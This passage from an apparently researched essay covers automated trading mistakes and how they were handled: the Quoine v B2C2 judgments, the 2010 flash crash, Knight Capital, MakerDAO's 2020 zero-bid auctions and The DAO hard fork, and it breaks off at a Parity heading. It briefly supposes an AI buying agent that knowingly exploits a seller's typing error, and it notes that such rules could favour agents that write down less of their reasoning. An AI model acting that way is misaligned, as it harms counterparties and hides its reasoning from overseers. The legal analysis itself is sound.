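Lord Mance's main criticism of the majority's test was that almost no programmer could fail it. To fail it, Boonen would have had to foresee these particular trades or believe that every possible trade at 10 BTC would be a mistake. He did not believe this, since he had set the price partly for market events too strange to predict. But no such event had happened, and B2C2, connected to 15 exchanges, could confirm this within moments. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not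 accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same trades could have followed if a mouse had chewed through a cable.

The majority considered it "wholly artificial" to ask what the parties would have done as humans on a trading floor. The parties had chosen to let programs trade for them without seeing the terms first, and they had not bargained for a right to review the results. A court that asked this would give them a protection they had chosen to do without.

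Both positions have drawbacks. Under the majority's rule, a programmer who never asks why anyone would accept an absurd price is safer than one who thinks it through. The equitable rule reduces this advantage because it extends to what the programmer ought to have known, but it also requires unconscionable behaviour. An exchange therefore needs a clear cancellation clause and has to tell its customers about it.

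Lord Mance's rule would have prevented a windfall of several million dollars, but it works only if somebody discovers the mistake early. He accepted that a court must protect innocent third parties, and that it might refuse to undo the trades if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an honest buyer. Nobody argued that the overnight sales prevented cancellation, but almost a third of the bitcoin had been sold by the next day, and the argument would have become stronger with each further day. In effect, his rule leaves less time to cancel trades as programs trade faster.

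### Applying the rule to AI agents

It is unclear how the majority's rule would apply to an AI agent. Tracing a program's output back to the programmer's state of mind makes sense for software that follows written instructions. But nobody writes out in advance how an agent based on a language model will respond to each offer, and it may respond differently to the same offer the second time. The trial judge expected that the law would have to develop, especially for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". The majority thought existing law was adequate for the case before them and left any more fundamental redesign to legislators.

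Suppose a company's AI agent is looking for a dataset that normally costs $1,000 and finds it on sale for $4. The agent writes in its working notes that the seller has probably made a typing error, but buys it anyway. A human employee who did this would have actual knowledge of the mistake, and the contract would probably be void. It is hard to say who knew when the buyer is an agent. The developer of the underlying model has never heard of the dataset, and the company only told the agent to look for good prices. If only people's knowledge counts, the company may keep a bargain it would have lost if an employee had made the purchase.

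A court could treat the agent's notes as the company's knowledge. This would probably be fairer to the seller, but it would also favour agents that write down less of their reasoning. The court could instead ask what the company ought to have expected. If a company tells its agent to buy anything priced far below the market, some of the purchases will probably exploit mistakes, so the company has a weak claim to be surprised. The majority's rule already includes the knowledge of whoever runs the program, so a company that reads the notes and lets the agent carry on could not plead ignorance about later purchases.

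Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see the transaction rather than on what anyone was thinking when the software was built. He wrote that the law must adapt to artificial intelligence, but he was the only judge who voted for that test.

### Cancelling by price in May 2010

US stock exchanges, by contrast, can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades based on price alone, regardless of what either side knew.

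Exchanges cancelled trades after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to 30 September 2010. According to the passages TraderPlanet quotes, the major share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. A large investor's computerised sell order had set off the fall.

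Some shares suddenly had almost no serious offers left. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes trades at a penny and at $100,000. Automated orders had reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote continuously, but never expected to trade at. B2C2's fallback price was similar, since it kept a program running and its author thought a trade at that level was unlikely.

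After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, agreed to cancel trades made at prices more than 60% away from the security's 2:40 pm price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Nobody needed to go to court, and the market makers could not keep their windfalls by arguing that they had posted the stub quotes innocently.

But a price threshold treats very similar losses differently. For example, a share that stood at $40 at 2:40 pm, fell sharply and then recovered to $40 would have had a 60% threshold of $16. An investor whose automatic order sold 1,000 shares at $15.90 would have got them back and lost nothing. Another investor who sold 1,000 shares at $16.10 a few seconds earlier would have had no remedy and lost $23,900. FOW notes that many trades at badly depressed prices stood, so many investors must have been in the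 second position.

Cancellation could also hurt traders on the other side. A trader who bought at $15.90 and resold at $30 had apparently made $14.10 a share. The exchange would then cancel the purchase but let the resale stand, because $30 was only 25% below the starting price. The trader would have to deliver shares they no longer owned, and if they bought replacements at $40, they would lose $10 a share. They could not be sure of the outcome until after the close, so even a careful trader had no good way to avoid this.

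The SEC then proposed fixed thresholds, which became part of the exchanges' rules on circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share after a sharp move. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, an exchange would cancel trades at least 10% away from the price that triggered the halt for shares priced at $25 or less, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. If a $20 share triggered a halt at $18, sales at $16.20 or below would be cancelled, whereas a 60% rule would have covered only sales below $8. A seller at $16.50 would still lose $3.50 a share, but fewer people would suffer very large losses, and traders could work out in advance which trades would stand.

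### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, sent a huge number of unintended orders to the market. Most were at prices too ordinary to count as clearly erroneous. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an automated program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

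The program contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped this function once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test the old function again. In July 2012 its staff installed new code that reused the old function's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August that server received 212 small customer orders. They activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

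In about 45 minutes, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. On average, each customer order produced almost 19,000 trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From about 8 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled function, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions grow as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders, and Knight had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. While the program was still trading, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Staff detected the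 problem quickly but did not understand it well enough to repair it, and it was costing more than $10 million a minute on average. Knight would have lost much less if it had disconnected the system before trying to diagnose the fault.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, out of about 148 in the early count reported by IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*. Knight had to close its other positions at market prices. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reports a trading loss of $461.1 million and a further charge of $143 million for damage to the firm's brand and competitive position. The trading loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions, whereas Quoine's borrowers would have lost more than 99% of what they paid if their trades had stood. Knight's percentage was smaller because it could close its positions in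 large, active markets, but the positions were so big that the loss still nearly destroyed the firm. Its shareholders lost 70% of their stake, and a group of firms led by Jefferies rescued it.

Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the decision to let most of the trades stand. Financial Planning reports that she told an industry meeting there was no good reason "to socialize the losses from their technology mistakes broadly through the markets". This seems right in Knight's case. Cancelling all the trades would have moved part of the loss to firms that had done nothing wrong and given brokers less reason to test their software.

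Her argument does not cover the investors who happened to be trading the same shares. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some investors got better prices as a result, and others got worse ones. Since the New York exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, it let the trades in at least 31 of these 37 stand. An investor who bought one of them 10% too high paid for Knight's mistake, unless the price stayed up. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the SEC fined Knight for its poor controls, but the fine did not compensate these investors.

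Knight had also made a smaller mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not examine whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's changes would prevent only the same problem from happening again. A firm that investigates a recoverable loss can still suffer a larger one if it looks only at the immediate cause.

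After the 2012 loss, the SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its procedures for installing software, limiting its total exposure and responding to incidents. The SEC thought a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. Schapiro had no concrete plans to change the rules on cancelling trades. The industry instead proposed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a firm whose orders were out of control.

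### The current rule

US exchanges have since moved further away from cancelling trades. In a notice from the SEC (2022), FINRA proposed to make its trial rules on erroneous trades permanent and to allow reviews in fewer circumstances. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), which match those of other US stock exchanges, now normally let a trade stand if it happened within the share's price band. Most shares have such a band during regular trading hours. It is a range around a recent reference price, and exchanges should not let trades happen outside it.

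The exchange can still review a trade if the bands do not cover the share or if no band was available at the time. It can also review a trade if its own systems failed and let the trade through outside the band, or if the trade happened after the share's main exchange had halted trading. The last exception is a wrong reference price, which can arise with newly issued shares, after events such as a company restructuring, or when trading resumes without an auction after a pause. Even then, the exchange will cancel the trade only if its price was at least a set distance from the corrected reference.

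Bands solve the worst problem of 2010, because a trader no longer has to wait until the evening to learn whether an ordinary trade will be cancelled. They would also stop an order at 250 times the market price before anyone could rely on it. But someone who sells in a panic at the bottom of the band has no claim. A program like Knight's could also still do a lot of damage, since a band limits the price of each trade but not the number of trades. A band must also be set around a recent market price. Two AI agents that agree on a price for a custom dataset usually have none, so the exchanges' solution would be hard to copy for such trades.

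## Loan collateral auctioned to bots for almost nothing

In March 2020, bots bought millions of dollars' worth of ether for almost nothing, in auctions that had no price band and that no exchange could cancel. The bots were automated programs, and no AI agents took part. The auctions were part of MakerDAO, or Maker, a lending system made of smart contracts on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. Holders of MKR tokens vote on Maker's rules, and at the time the Maker Foundation developed its software.

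*Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) describes how MakerDAO's loans worked. A borrower locked ether in an account called a vault and received newly created Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The ether served as collateral, and its value had to stay at or above 150% of the debt. If it fell below this threshold, anyone could start a liquidation, in which the system seized the ether and auctioned it for Dai. The auction was supposed to raise enough to repay the loan plus a 13% penalty. The system then destroyed the repaid Dai so that collateral still backed all the Dai in circulation. The system used ether prices that were about an hour old, which gave borrowers time to repay or add ether.

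Outside traders called keepers bid in the auctions, mostly through bots, hoping to buy ether slightly below its market price. They had few rivals. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) counts an average of 2.63 bids per Maker auction. Keepers could lose money if the price of ether fell while their bids were tied up. In 641 auctions they lost about $467,000 in total.

### One vault with several bidders and with one

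Suppose a borrower locks up 50 ether at $194 each and takes out 5,000 Dai. The collateral is worth $9,700, or 194% of the debt. With these amounts, the percentage equals the price of ether in dollars, so liquidation becomes possible below $150. The price then drops to $130, and a keeper triggers an auction. The collateral is now worth $6,500, and the auction needs to raise 5,650 Dai.

In the first phase, keepers offer rising amounts of Dai for all 50 ether. Once someone offers the full 5,650 Dai, keepers compete to accept less ether for that sum. The auction closes when ten minutes pass without a better bid. When several keepers bid, the winner might pay the full 5,650 Dai for 45 ether, but a keeper with no competitors can bid almost nothing, wait ten minutes and take all 50.

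| | Several bidders | One bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Dai the winner pays | 5,650 | almost 0 |
| Ether the winner receives | 45 | 50 |
| Winner's gain at $130 per ether | $200 | $6,500 |
| Ether the borrower gets back | 5 | 0 |
| Dai left without collateral | 0 | 5,000 |

The borrower keeps the 5,000 Dai in both cases, but the near-zero bid costs them 5 ether, or $650, compared with a working auction. The system has a bigger problem, because 5,000 Dai are still in circulation with no collateral backing them. It would have been better if nobody had bid, because the old contracts restarted an auction until it received at least one bid, according to MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module*.

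### 12 and 13 March 2020

Ether fell 43% on 12 March, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) puts the fall at more than 50% over 36 hours, during a market panic over the coronavirus and an oil price war. So many people rushed to sell ether or protect their loans that Ethereum could not process all their transactions. Users compete for space on the network by offering fees, and the average fee rate rose more than sixfold.

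Price updates got stuck in the same queue. At one point Maker's price feed showed $166 while ether traded around $130. This gave some borrowers extra time, but when the update arrived, the price in Maker's system dropped by more than 20% in one step. The vault in the example would have gone straight from 166% to about 130%. Software set to add collateral at 160% would have had no chance to act, and Glassnode reports that such services failed to rescue many vaults.

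About four keeper operators were active, some with several bots. Congestion caused technical trouble that kept the Maker Foundation's own bot from bidding properly for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai and took several hours to find more. Dai was scarce everywhere, and its price reached almost $1.13. The other two keepers submitted large numbers of bids just above zero.

Competition disappeared quickly, according to Kjäer's hourly data. Almost 800 auctions ended between 3 and 4 pm on 12 March, at least three-quarters of them at a price close to zero. Bidding worked fairly well from 5 to 11 pm but then failed again. Between 1 and 2 am, at least half of the auctions ended at a price near zero.

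Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* traces one auction, number 1866. A bot bid zero at 15:59:50 UTC, and the network confirmed the bid 26 seconds later. At 16:08:01, with about two minutes left, a second bot bid much more and offered more than twice the first bot's fee rate. But Ethereum processes each account's transactions in numbered order, and the network's computers had dropped one of the second bot's earlier bids because its fee was too low. Every later bid had to wait for the missing one. At 16:15:31, after the auction had ended, the bot tried again with ten times the fee, but a higher fee could not fix the gap in the numbering.

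### The size of the loss

MakerDAO counted 4,447 auctions from around 1,200 vaults. Kjäer found 4,094 on the two days but looked only at loans backed by ether. Blocknative counted 3,994 and found that zero bids won 1,462 of them (36.6%). The news site ForkLog attributes the 1,462 figure to the research firm Whiterabbit. The three auction totals are close, so differences in scope probably explain most of the gap.

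According to Blocknative, the zero bidders took $8.32 million of collateral, which looks about right. The largest lot was 50 ether, so 1,462 full lots would contain 73,100 ether, and the total would value each ether at about $114. Ether traded between roughly $110 and $140 for most of that afternoon. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) values the collateral in all of the almost 4,000 auctions on 12 March at only $10.4 million, which is harder to reconcile with Blocknative's figure. If both were right, the auctions won by zero bids would have averaged about $5,700 of collateral, and the rest only about $800. The $10.4 million may measure something else, such as the Dai that bidders paid.

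Only 1,210 of Kjäer's 4,094 auctions raised the full target, so well over a thousand must have fallen short without a zero bid. Some could not have reached the target even with perfect competition. If ether fell by another quarter after a vault crossed the 150% threshold, the collateral was worth 112.5% of the debt, just below the 113% the auction had to raise. The one-hour delay that protected borrowers made such a shortfall more likely.

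MakerDAO put the resulting shortfall at a little over 5.4 million Dai, up from early estimates of about $4.5 million. Borrowers lost less than the full $8.32 million because they kept the Dai they had borrowed. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) quotes a member of the Maker community who estimated that borrowers got back up to $2.5 million less than they would have from perfect auctions. The two losses add up to about $7.9 million, close to what those who bid zero gained, although the estimates come from different calculations.

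Some individual losses were much larger than these averages. Glassnode reports that the largest liquidated vault lost about 35,000 ether, and that the owner of a much smaller one should have received around 74 ether but got nothing.

### Reasonable rules with a bad joint result

Faulty bots only partly explain the unusual results of March 2020, although *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* attributes the results to them. The Foundation's bot had problems, but most of the programs involved probably did what their designers intended.

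It makes sense for a keeper to open with a very low bid, because it loses only the transaction fee if a rival outbids it. If a bid costs $10 in fees and an unanswered one wins $6,500 of ether, the tactic breaks even when one bid in 650 succeeds. The keeper that had run out of Dai was right not to bid Dai it didn't have. The auction contract locked up the leading bidder's Dai to ensure it could pay, and sold to the highest bidder, as auctions normally do. Ethereum's computers dropped transactions with low fees to avoid being overwhelmed.

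Each of these rules relied on someone else to bid a realistic price. The designers could expect this as long as keepers failed for unrelated reasons. If two honest keepers are each unavailable 5% of the time, then both are unavailable at once only 0.25% of the time. But on 12 March the falling price caused the auctions, the congestion and much of the demand for Dai, so the keepers failed together when there was most to sell.

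High auction prices in normal times may also have contributed. Outside those two days, the median auction raised about 97% of the market price, which was excellent for borrowers but left keepers little profit. Kjäer suggests the low profit may have discouraged others from setting up bots.

Once an auction closed, the winner could take the ether out of Maker's contracts, and MKR holders could not get it back. Only a change to Ethereum itself, like the 2016 hard fork, could have returned it. MKR holders could change the rules for future auctions, but at the time such changes had a 24-hour security delay, and most of the liquidations happened within 18 hours.

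### The question of deliberate congestion

Blocknative called the liquidations "an engineered event". It had recorded transactions waiting to enter the blockchain and found that some accounts kept replacing their own low-fee transactions with nearly identical ones. One account did this 418 times in less than an hour. It usually offered a fee rate of about 5 gwei (billionths of an ether) when at least 30 was needed, so these transactions had little chance of going through. The small changes between versions helped them get past spam filters. More than 20 accounts did this within one minute on the morning of 12 March.

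This probably made the congestion worse, but it is weaker evidence of a plan to win the auctions. Most of the activity came hours before the worst auctions. Blocknative did not know who owned the accounts and acknowledged that the pattern might come from another trading strategy, in which bots try to place a transaction directly behind someone else's. It also said its findings were still in progress, and it sells tools for monitoring this kind of problem. Nearly three weeks after the crash, MakerDAO said there was not enough evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

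Glassnode describes one liquidator, probably a bot, that took advantage of the delays, and several others that copied it after noticing the strange results. The liquidators that bid zero could have exploited the congestion without causing it, since a single accidental success would have been enough to show them what was possible.

### Repairing the system

MKR holders made the first changes within a day. They extended the time allowed for a better bid from ten minutes to six hours, which gave keepers much longer to deal with a stuck transaction. They also raised the maximum lot size from 50 to 500 ether, so the same amount of collateral would need fewer auctions. But a six-hour auction can lock up a keeper's Dai for longer, which makes keepers more likely to run out of Dai. To reduce that risk, they limited how much debt could be up for auction at once in a later version of the contracts.

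To cover the missing Dai, the system created and sold new MKR. The Block (2020) reports that each bidder put up 50,000 Dai to win up to 250 MKR. By 29 March the system had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. Existing MKR owners, who controlled the auction rules, paid for most of the shortfall because the new tokens diluted their holdings. Dai holders had collateral behind their tokens again.

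The early results were good. Only 62% of the 102 ether auctions between 14 and 16 March raised their full target, but all 356 between 17 March and 17 November did. Borrowers also became more careful, rescuing 89% of the debt that came close to liquidation, up from about 59% before the crash, although Kjäer thinks this was partly because larger and more professionally managed vaults had joined. No crash like the one in March tested either improvement. Ether fell about 30% in September, but over four days, and the debt up for auction that month peaked at less than 2% of the new limit.

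### What the borrowers received

The borrowers who had lost their collateral got nothing from the MKR sale. In September 2020, MKR holders voted on whether to compensate them. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) offered several levels of compensation, up to 24.67% of the collateral's value. If the collateral had sold for exactly 150% of the debt, subtracting the debt and the 13% penalty would have left that share (37/150).

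The poll based the collateral's value on the debt and the 150% threshold rather than the lower market price during the crash. For the vault in the example, this gives a value of 7,500 Dai and a maximum payment of 1,850 Dai, paid in the form of 7.4 MKR. A perfect auction at $130 per ether would have returned only $850, so the highest option was generous, but a smaller percentage could have come close to the actual loss.

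Only 38 MKR holders voted, with one vote per token, and 65% of the votes were against any compensation. CoinDesk pointed out that holders had a financial reason to refuse, because paying compensation would have required creating more MKR. The borrowers had no vote unless they also owned MKR. Under the terms of the poll, the result was final.

One borrower, Peter Johnson, had already filed a class action in April 2020. He accused the Maker Foundation and related organisations of misrepresenting the risks and sought more than $28 million. *$28M MakerDAO 'Black Thursday' Lawsuit Moves to Arbitration* (CoinDesk, 2020) reports that the judge paused the case that September and sent it to arbitration, as the Foundation's terms of service required. The same judge dismissed all the claims on 22 February 2023, according to *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023), a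 notice from Skadden, the defendants' law firm.

The judge gave Johnson about a month to amend the complaint. He filed a new version against a single company, Maker Ecosystem Growth Holdings, which agreed in April 2023 to pay $1.16 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash*. The judge approved the settlement on 9 February 2024, almost four years after the auctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024). Before any legal fees, the settlement was about 14% of the $8.3 million in losses that Johnson alleged, or 46% of the $2.5 million estimate.

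### Replacing rising bids with a falling price

Maker also redesigned the auctions completely. According to *StableSims* (2022), it did so because keepers had to lock up their Dai and auctions could end far from the market price. The MKR vote to activate the new design opened on 19 April 2021. MakerDAO's *The Liquidations 2.0 Upgrade Executive Vote is Live* (2021) says the work took a year.

The new auctions start at a high price, which falls until somebody buys. With the sample settings in MakerDAO's documentation, the starting price is 20% above the price in Maker's system, or $156 per ether in the example. At $126, a keeper might pay 5,650 Dai for about 44.8 ether, and the borrower would get the other 5.2 back. If nobody buys before the price falls below 60% of its starting level, here $93.60, the auction stops until someone restarts it. A lone keeper who waited until the last moment would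 still have to pay 4,680 Dai for all 50 ether. This would leave 320 Dai without collateral, compared with 5,000 under the old rules.

The old auctions gave rivals at least ten minutes to displace a bad bid, but this window was useless when no rival could get a bid through. The new design makes each purchase final immediately and instead limits how bad the price can be.

Keepers no longer need their own Dai either. With a flash loan, they can borrow Dai, buy the ether, sell it elsewhere and repay the loan in a single transaction. If they cannot repay, Ethereum reverses the whole transaction, so the lender loses nothing. MKR holders can also halt new liquidations, auction restarts or all purchases without the usual security delay.

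Under the new design, keepers still need a network that processes their transactions and a market where they can sell ether for Dai. If either is missing, the auction stalls, and the ether may lose more value before anyone can restart the auction. Each restart uses the latest price in Maker's system, so the lowest possible sale price can also fall each time. In August 2021 Kjäer reported that almost all auctions under the new design had covered their debt, but he thought only a comparable crash would really test it.

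### The crash of October 2025

Crypto markets crashed again on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Ether lost about 20% in half an hour, according to Chaos Labs (2025), a firm that analyses risks in crypto lending. Across the market, automated systems closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money. They closed $3.21 billion of this in a single minute, according to CoinGecko.

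Automated lending held up well overall. Aave, another large lending system, had some loans that its collateral did not cover, but it earned more from liquidations than it lost, for a net profit of $1.5 million. Halm (2025), in *Flash Crash Liquidations and Market Resilience*, makes the slightly stronger claim that Aave avoided bad debt. Chaos Labs' *Market Volatility Risk Update* (2025) reports a similar result for a third lender, Venus, whose liquidation income exceeded its bad debt of about $1.38 million.

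These results are encouraging, but they don't cover Maker's auctions, and ether fell less sharply than in 2020. Under Maker's old 150% threshold, a further 20% fall would have left collateral worth 120% of the debt, enough to cover the loan and the penalty. A 43% fall would have left it worth less than 86% of the debt, too little to repay the loan even if it sold at full market price. The October 2025 figures therefore don't show how Maker's redesigned auctions would perform in a repeat of March 2020.

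The exchanges had more trouble than the lenders. The price of USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to $0.65 on the exchange Binance. Binance's software used this price to value customers' collateral and closed thousands of their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that some of these customers would have stayed solvent if the software had also used prices from other exchanges.

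When such liquidations do not raise enough money, exchanges can close other customers' profitable positions to cover the gap. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of a token and has an equally large bet that its price will fall, so the gains and losses should roughly cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet during a crash and the trader's tokens then lose another $200,000 in value, the trader bears that whole loss.

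## Smart contract losses that were reversed and one that was not

The bots that won MakerDAO's auctions kept their ether because only a change to Ethereum itself could have taken it back. Ethereum's users had made such a change once, in July 2016, after an attacker took ether from an investment fund called The DAO. They did not make one in 2017, when someone locked about $150 million inside wallets that ran on software from the company Parity. In May 2025 the operators of another blockchain, Sui, voted within a week to recover most of what a thief had taken from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The contracts in all three cases were automated programs, and there is no sign that AI agents took part. But AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in such contracts on their own, at least in simulations.

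### How one contract calls another

A user runs a smart contract by sending a transaction that names the contract, one of its functions and any money to include. The contract can call a function in another contract, and it then pauses partway through its own instructions until the other contract finishes. A payment can cause the same pause, because sending ether to a contract can run that contract's code. Ethereum treats the whole chain of calls as one transaction, so nobody can intervene before it finishes.

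A deployed contract has a fixed address, and normally nobody can change its code. This protects users, since an owner who could change the code could use that power to take their money. Some developers use a proxy, a contract that holds the money and passes each call to another contract containing the logic. The owner can later make repairs by pointing the proxy to new logic, but users then have to trust the owner. Most exploited contracts could not be repaired this way. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a proxy in only 153 of the 541 real incidents they collected.

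### How The DAO lost its ether

The DAO sold tokens for ether in May 2016, and the token holders were going to vote on which projects to fund. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, it raised about 11.5 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up 14% of all ether in existence. To leave, token holders had to call a function named "split", which moved their share into a new "child DAO" with the same code instead of letting them withdraw it directly.

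The contract was flawed because it paid out before it updated its records. Suppose a simpler contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to an attacker and 90 to other people. Its withdrawal function checks the caller's recorded balance, sends that amount and then sets the record to zero. The attacker withdraws to a contract of their own, whose code responds to each payment by calling the withdrawal function again. The first call is still waiting for its payment to finish, so it has not yet set the record to zero.

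| Moment | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the contract | Ether paid to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After the 1st payment | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| After the 2nd payment | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| After the 10th payment | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| After all the calls finish | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every check passes because the record still shows 10 ether. Swapping the last two steps would fix this, because the balance would already be zero by the time the call was repeated.

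People knew about this type of flaw before the attack. Peter Vessenes of the Blockchain Foundation published a warning on 9 June, and five days later CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) described the problem as reportedly fixed. But correcting the source code did not change the contract that held the money, and Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) pointed out that The DAO had no easy way to update itself. According to teaching slides by Osterrieder (2025), people suggested moving the contract's funds to safety but did not agree on a plan in time. On 17 June, an attacker began to move about 3.64 million ether, almost a third of the total, into a child DAO.

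### What the waiting period made possible

The rules that made it hard for members to leave also delayed the attacker. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Buterin, wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about another 27 days. According to Hacking Distributed, converting a child DAO back into ether would take a further 34 days. The delays total about 61 days, which would explain why a remedy that took 33 days was still in time.

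A group of friendly hackers acted first, using the same flaw from 21 June to move about 8.1 million ether into their own child DAOs before anyone else could steal it. They could have attacked the thief's child DAO the same way, but BitMEX notes that the thief could have done the same to them, and the two sides might have gone on splitting forever.

Buterin proposed a soft fork, a change that makes the network's rules stricter. Ethereum's computers would have rejected any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children, which would have frozen the money without returning it. On 24 June, Szilágyi asked the community for its view in *DAO Wars* (2016). Four days later, researchers reported that the soft fork had a denial-of-service vulnerability (Hacking Distributed, *Posts from June 2016*, 2016), which would have let attackers clog the network. The developers dropped the soft fork.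 If they had had only a few days to respond, they might have released it before anyone noticed the vulnerability.

The remaining option was a hard fork, which allows something the old rules forbid, in this case a transfer of ether without the owner's signature. Wilcke (2016) set out the details on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork*, written for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move the ether from The DAO and its children into a withdrawal contract, where token holders could collect 1 ether for every 100 tokens. The Foundation said it could not decide alone. An online vote would determine whether Geth, its version of the Ethereum software, adopted the fork by default, but the operators of Ethereum's computers could still choose either setting.

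The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners, who added new blocks to the chain, had adopted it. Token holders had already received 4.5 million ether when he wrote this. According to BitMEX, they had collected 97.3% of the total by 19 November 2017.

The fork left the old transactions in the ledger and moved the ether back in one extra step, so someone who had received an ordinary payment in June could still spend it. Fortune (2016) described the fork as a "full rollback" of the attacker's transactions, which makes it sound more disruptive than it was. The transfer worked because the stolen ether was still in the child DAO. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of people, a fork would have had to take it from those buyers or create new ether for the victims.

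Even so, the fork did not make up everyone's losses, because the withdrawal contract paid whoever held the tokens at the time of the claim. If an investor had sold 10,000 tokens for 60 ether after the attack, the buyer could collect 100 ether for them, and the investor was still 40 ether short.

### The dispute over the fork

Fortune (2016) quotes an open letter published the day after the attack by someone claiming to be the attacker. The writer said they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of The DAO's code. The DAO's promoters had made this provocative argument easier to make by presenting the fund as one that would run on the principle that "code is law". Investors who had accepted that principle when they expected high returns were in a weak position to reject it after a loss.

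Others cared less about the attacker's rights than about the precedent. If people could change the ledger for a good reason, a government or a powerful company could press them to do it for a bad one. In *The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence*, users who rejected the fork promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". Buterin and several other prominent Ethereum developers also had a conflict of interest, because they were curators of The DAO, responsible for handling its disputes and emergencies.

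Supporters of the fork could reply that investors had agreed to a fund, whatever its code allowed. The attacker's case was also much weaker than B2C2's in the Singapore dispute. The judges there accepted that B2C2's programmer had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, while The DAO's attacker wrote code to do that. Leaving the theft alone would also have given one anonymous person about 4% of all ether.

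The other main argument for the fork was that a blockchain's rules have always depended on which software people choose to run. In The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, the university lecturer Paul Dylan-Ennis says that in extreme situations "the social layer can ultimately overturn the technical one" if enough people agree. This seems right as a description, but it doesn't settle when people should overturn the technical layer, since a large majority can agree on something unfair.

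Those who disagreed with the fork kept running the old software, and their chain survived as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount of ETC, the old chain's currency. An exchange listed ETC on 23 July, and its price reached a third of ether's. On 26 July, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain but had never opposed other chains that used its code.

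The theft was never reversed on Ethereum Classic. The attacker moved the money there on 6 September 2016 and kept about 3.64 million ETC. BitMEX valued this at $66.6 million in November 2017, slightly more than the roughly $60 million the ether was worth on the day of the theft. Without the fork, the attacker would have had the same amount of ether, worth about $1.3 billion by then.

The friendly hackers controlled another 8.1 million ETC on the old chain. In August 2016, a group that had taken over these funds tried to exchange about 3 million ETC for other currencies without announcing it. After the exchanges froze most of the money, the group decided to return ETC to the token holders instead. The token holders had no say in the original plan, though the group's members may have meant well. The groups that ran the withdrawal contracts on both chains could also withdraw all the unclaimed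 money at any time.

Developers learned from the attack to update balances before paying, though some don't. The same type of flaw accounts for 9% of the incidents in Huang and colleagues' collection, which starts in 2020.

### The Parity freeze

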